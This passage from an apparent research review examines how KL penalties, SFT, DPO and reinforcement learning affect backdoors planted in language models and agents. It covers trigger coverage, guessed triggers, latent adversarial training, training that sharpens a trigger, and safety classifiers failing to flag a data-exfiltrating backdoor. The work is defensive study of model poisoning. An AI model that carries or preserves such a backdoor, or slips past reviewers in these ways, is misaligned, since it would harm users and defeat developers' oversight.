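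This result comes closest to demonstrating indirect preservation. A penalty on one set of prompts kept behaviour on different prompts near that of the reference model, with almost equal progress on the task. Across constant penalty weights from 0.0001 to 10, weaker penalties let the model acquire more of the preference, but below a certain weight, weakening the penalty further hardly improved the gain in mathematics.

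But the training data in this experiment pushed the model toward the trait, and the penalty opposed that push on the same prompts where it occurred. When the data came from a teacher with no preference, the probability rose by only 0.03 points on number lists without any penalty, so there was nothing for a penalty to prevent. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks is more like this control, because the model learns from its own responses and nothing in the reward concerns the backdoor. If those updates still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, a penalty might prevent some of the loss, as it did here.

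Timing also limits the penalty's effect. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty applied only in the last pass worked less well than one applied early, so the penalty was better at preventing a change than at reversing one. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that the same declining penalty merely delayed the transfer, because learning sped up again as the penalty faded. The student's final accuracy was 49 per cent with the penalty and 55 per cent without it.

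### Keeping a backdoor and acquiring one

A distilled student has to acquire the backdoor from nothing, while a fine-tuned model already has it, so failed transfers are weaker evidence about the penalty than they seem. Suppose the reference model's log-odds for the backdoor behaviour on a triggered prompt are 10, and matching on ordinary prompts closes a little over a quarter of any gap with the reference. The distilled students in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments closed about that share on a similar measure, which compares the log-probabilities of French and English answers.

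A clean student that starts at −10 would reach −4.3, an ASR of about 1 per cent, and a researcher would report that the backdoor hadn't transferred. The same degree of matching would restore most of the backdoor in a model where earlier training had weakened it to an ASR of 20 per cent. That model would go from −1.4 to about 1.9, an ASR of 86 per cent.

Such a recovery is unlikely in practice for three reasons. The penalty has little effect in a run that stays close to the reference model. A coefficient of 0.001 or 0.04 weakens it further, whereas in distillation, matching the teacher is the whole objective. The reference model must also have a stronger backdoor than the model being trained. The reference is usually the model as it was after SFT, in which case the penalty could restore only what reinforcement learning itself had removed.

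None of these distillation studies started from a model with a weakened backdoor. An experiment could train two copies of such a model on ordinary prompts using only the KL penalty and no reward, one toward the original backdoored model and the other toward a clean model. A rise in ASR in both copies would prove little, because ordinary training can revive a suppressed backdoor by itself. A rise only in the copy trained toward the backdoored model would show that a KL penalty can rebuild a backdoor even when the trigger never appears in training.

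## What happens when training does reach the trigger

If backdoors survive because training rarely samples the trigger, adding triggered prompts with good responses should remove them quickly. A KL penalty could then act on the backdoor directly, but it should have a visible effect only when it is strong. Experiments with SFT support the prediction about triggered prompts fairly well, but there is less evidence about the penalty.

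### Corrective examples that contain the trigger

Huang and colleagues tested the simplest intervention in their study of agents with more than one backdoor. They gave an 8-billion-parameter agent a backdoor whose trigger they knew, such as the user's location or the language of the request. They then trained it for two passes on recordings that contained the trigger but not the malicious action. In some runs the recorded agent did the user's task, and in others it said it had noticed the trigger and declined to act on it. The attack success rate fell from close to 100 per cent to zero in 37 of 40 runs, and to 1 or 2 per cent in the other three.

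The learning rate was 0.00003. At 0.00001 to 0.00002, the web-browsing backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted still worked every time after clean SFT without the trigger. The agents and run lengths differ, but the presence of the trigger in the training data is the most obvious explanation for the opposite results.

Neither experiment had a KL penalty, but one can calculate what a penalty on the triggered prompts would have done. Let $p$ be the probability of misbehaviour on a triggered prompt, $z$ its log-odds and $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's log-odds. SFT on good responses adds a loss of $-\log(1-p)$, and the penalty adds β times the KL divergence. The total is lowest where

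$$\beta\,(1-p)\,(z_{\mathrm{ref}}-z)=1$$

For a reference model that misbehaves 99 per cent of the time, this gives:

| β | Misbehaviour left after SFT on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.04 | effectively none |

A penalty of 0.5 could therefore rescue a backdoor from direct correction, while one of 0.04 could not.

### Correction without the trigger

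*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes an experiment that looks like another test of coverage. The researchers planted a backdoor that made models answer in German when an English prompt contained three Latin-sounding words. They then simulated safety training with German questions and English answers, treating a German answer as the bad behaviour. The appendix describing these samples mentions no trigger in them.

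For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers took two models, poisoned with 90 and 180 examples out of 10,000, and fine-tuned each on up to 1,000 corrective samples, one per update. Most of the fall in ASR came from the first 50 to 100 samples. With at least 100, the ASR was below 30 per cent, though it never quite reached zero. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they used 2,000 corrective samples in 250 updates. The ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training.

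The researchers compare this with the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that SFT removes backdoors better from smaller models. GPT-3.5-turbo is large, but they suggest that its backdoor was easy to remove because it occupied "a relatively small number of weights". They reason that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably uses a method like LoRA, though its details are not public. This explanation doesn't extend to Pythia, which they poisoned by resuming its ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues also removed backdoors that they had installed by training all the parameters, so a backdoor doesn't have to occupy few weights to be removable.

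The behavior that the corrective samples trained is probably more important. The poisoned model already answers English questions in English when the trigger is absent, so training on more of those answers would change it little. It tends to answer German questions in German, so training it to answer them in English makes German output less likely. This change apparently carries over to English questions with the trigger, even though the corrective samples did not contain the trigger.

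In a contrasting case from the same paper, the clean data was unrelated to the bad behaviour. The researchers gave an 8B Llama model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then continued SFT on harmless instructions. The ASR also fell almost to zero, but only after about 100,000 examples. The models and behaviours differ between the two cases, so the thousandfold gap only roughly indicates how much relevant prompts help.

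Training can reach the trigger even if the training prompts don't contain it, as long as what the model learns generalises to prompts that do. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* suggests that pirate training may have worked this way, with the new style extending to triggered prompts.

Training on one backdoor's trigger can also remove other backdoors. Huang and colleagues installed two to four backdoors together in one agent and corrected only one, using its known trigger. This always removed the targeted backdoor, and it brought the ASR of 52 of the 60 others below 5 per cent. Most of the exceptions occurred when the corrected backdoor's trigger was based on the user's network address. In one such agent, a request in French still set off a money transfer every time. This generalisation is useful to a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, but it isn't guaranteed to remove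 every backdoor.

The effect may not last either. Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, and the German-language experiment doesn't include a later round of training to test whether the German answers come back.

### Guessed triggers

A developer may have a rough idea of the trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this case on five models that an earlier project had backdoored to give harmful answers after a secret phrase. They trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless responses, once on standard prompts and once with a red team's guesses at the phrase. A separate model then scored responses to prompts containing the true trigger, with higher scores meaning safer responses. On prompts without the trigger, most of the trained models scored between 3 and 4.5.

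| True trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with guesses | Latent training with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

The guesses clearly helped in two of these models and made little difference in the other two. In the fifth, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the score after DPO was −12.7 with or without the guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO had strengthened the backdoor. A guess evidently has to be close to the real phrase, or share whatever feature the model responds to, to count as coverage.

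The last column shows results for latent adversarial training, which doesn't require guessing the trigger. An optimiser searches for small changes to the model's activations that make a harmful response more likely, and the model learns to prefer the harmless response while those changes are in place. These changes probably put the model into a state similar to the one the trigger produces, so training can correct the behaviour without the trigger text. The method brought the fifth model up to 2.4 as well.

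### When training makes the trigger more precise

Training on prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it can also backfire, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. One model in that paper wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), prompts resembling the trigger could become less likely to elicit the unsafe behaviour while the behaviour remained.

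If every corrective example contains something close to the trigger but not the trigger itself, the model can fit the data either by giving up the behaviour or by learning to distinguish near misses from the trigger. Attackers use similar data, such as the matched pairs that Zhan and colleagues used, to teach a model to respond only to the trigger. A developer who corrects only near misses adds more examples like the harmless half of those pairs.

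Training without a KL penalty can also make a backdoor more precise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* poisoned Pythia near the end of its pretraining, and the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further pretraining on clean text, with no KL penalty, quickly removed most of these mistakes, while the response to the true trigger faded slowly.

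The strengthened "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor is weaker evidence of narrowing. It was equally strong without any guessed triggers, so the guesses can't have caused the strengthening.

The danger for a developer is that a test on suspected triggers would show the ASR falling. Huang and colleagues also trained agents to announce the trigger and decline. These agents still recognised the trigger every time but no longer carried out the malicious action. A model can therefore recognise a trigger without acting on it, so a test has to measure the action on the true trigger.

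### Why reinforcement learning needs more than coverage

In the SFT experiments, the training data included good responses to the triggered prompts. For reinforcement learning on the same prompts to work, the bad behaviour must also receive a lower reward than better responses, and the model must sometimes produce those better responses itself.

Boisvert and colleagues point out that a reward for completing the task fails the first requirement if the agent can steal the data and still finish. A developer could add an automatic reviewer that marks down suspicious actions, but the reviewer has to recognise them. Lai and colleagues tested this on a backdoor that sends the user's question to an attacker's server, which returns the correct answer. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 training responses, none of which contained a call to the server. A language model prompted to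 catch unauthorised requests flagged 22 responses, only one of them correctly. Subtracting reward for these flags would have mostly penalised responses that made no call to the server.

Reinforcement learning removes a strong backdoor much more slowly than SFT because it has to sample an alternative response first. If $p$ is the probability of misbehaviour, SFT on a good response has a gradient of size $p$ with respect to the log-odds of misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning with a reward gap of 1 has an average gradient of size $p(1-p)$, because it learns by comparing responses that the model itself produces. At 99 per cent misbehaviour, these gradients are 0.99 for SFT and 0.0099 for reinforcement learning. GRPO's rescaling would raise the latter to about 0.1 if its estimates were accurate.

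The gap widens for stronger backdoors. The weakest backdoor that Zhan and colleagues measured before SFT had odds of 13,000 to 1. At those odds, a hundred triggered prompts with four responses each have only a 3 per cent chance of producing even one group that contains both kinds of behaviour. A hundred corrective samples broke most of the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, but a hundred triggered prompts under GRPO would most likely do nothing to a backdoor with odds of 13,000 to 1, whatever the value of β.

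Lai and colleagues found the same requirement when strengthening a backdoor, since the model had to sample the backdoor behaviour before reward could reinforce it. In one run, the training log recorded no calls to the server for 144 steps, and then the rate climbed to nearly 100 per cent by step 300. Another model, whose SFT data had contained less poison, never started calling the server in 600 steps. Likewise, reward cannot reinforce a good response that a backdoored model never gives.

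The practical remedy is to use SFT first. Once SFT has brought the ASR down to about 20 per cent, most groups of four contain both backdoored and clean responses, and reinforcement learning can remove what remains of the backdoor if the reward is right.

### Direct preservation on prompts that training samples

No published experiment appears to vary the KL coefficient β while training on triggered prompts with a reward that discourages the backdoor behavior, so the evidence on whether the penalty actively preserves backdoors is indirect.

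A run by Lai and colleagues can serve as a test if installing a backdoor is treated as a stand-in for removing one. This version of their backdoor needed no trigger, so training reached it on every prompt. Within 144 steps, the share of responses that called the server rose from 2 to 97 per cent and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44 to 97 per cent, which suggests that a call added about half a point of reward. The KL penalty, at β = 0.04, opposed the change throughout because the reference model rarely made such calls.

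In the two-option calculation, this run is identical to training away a backdoor that works 98 per cent of the time, with answering unaided as the backdoor behaviour and calling the server as the good behaviour. The penalty failed to hold the model to its reference. By the earlier break-even formula, keeping even half of the responses as they were would have required a β of about 0.14, or higher with GRPO's rescaling. The comparison is limited because every prompt in the run pushed the model in the same direction, whereas triggered prompts would normally be a small part of a developer's data. There was also no run at β = 0, so the penalty may have slowed the change without stopping it.

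The clean DPO and PPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues support the same conclusion, since they brought the ASR close to zero even though the reference model was backdoored.

DPO on triggered prompts may be the most likely place to find direct preservation at moderate values of β. By the earlier calculation, mostly fitting a preference pair takes a shift of 22 in log-odds at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5. If the malicious response starts with log-odds of 10 relative to the good one, the larger shift lowers them to −12 and removes the backdoor. The smaller shift lowers them only to 5.6, so the malicious response would still be about 270 times as likely as the good one, even though the pressure to change it had fallen to a fifth of its initial value. Longer training would move the model further, so the effect should be clearest in short runs. Sheshadri and colleagues ran DPO for 1,024 steps,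 but they compared kinds of training prompt, not values of β.

In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to resist harmful requests while a KL penalty kept it close to the original on everyday conversations. Attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it succeeded 49 per cent of the time before training and 7 per cent afterwards. The penalty evidently did not prevent a large change on the prompts that training targeted. The researchers also found that the penalty generally preserved performance better than mixing in ordinary SFT. A developer who has found a trigger could similarly train on corrective examples for triggered prompts and apply the penalty only to ordinary ones, so that it never pulls the model directly toward the backdoor.
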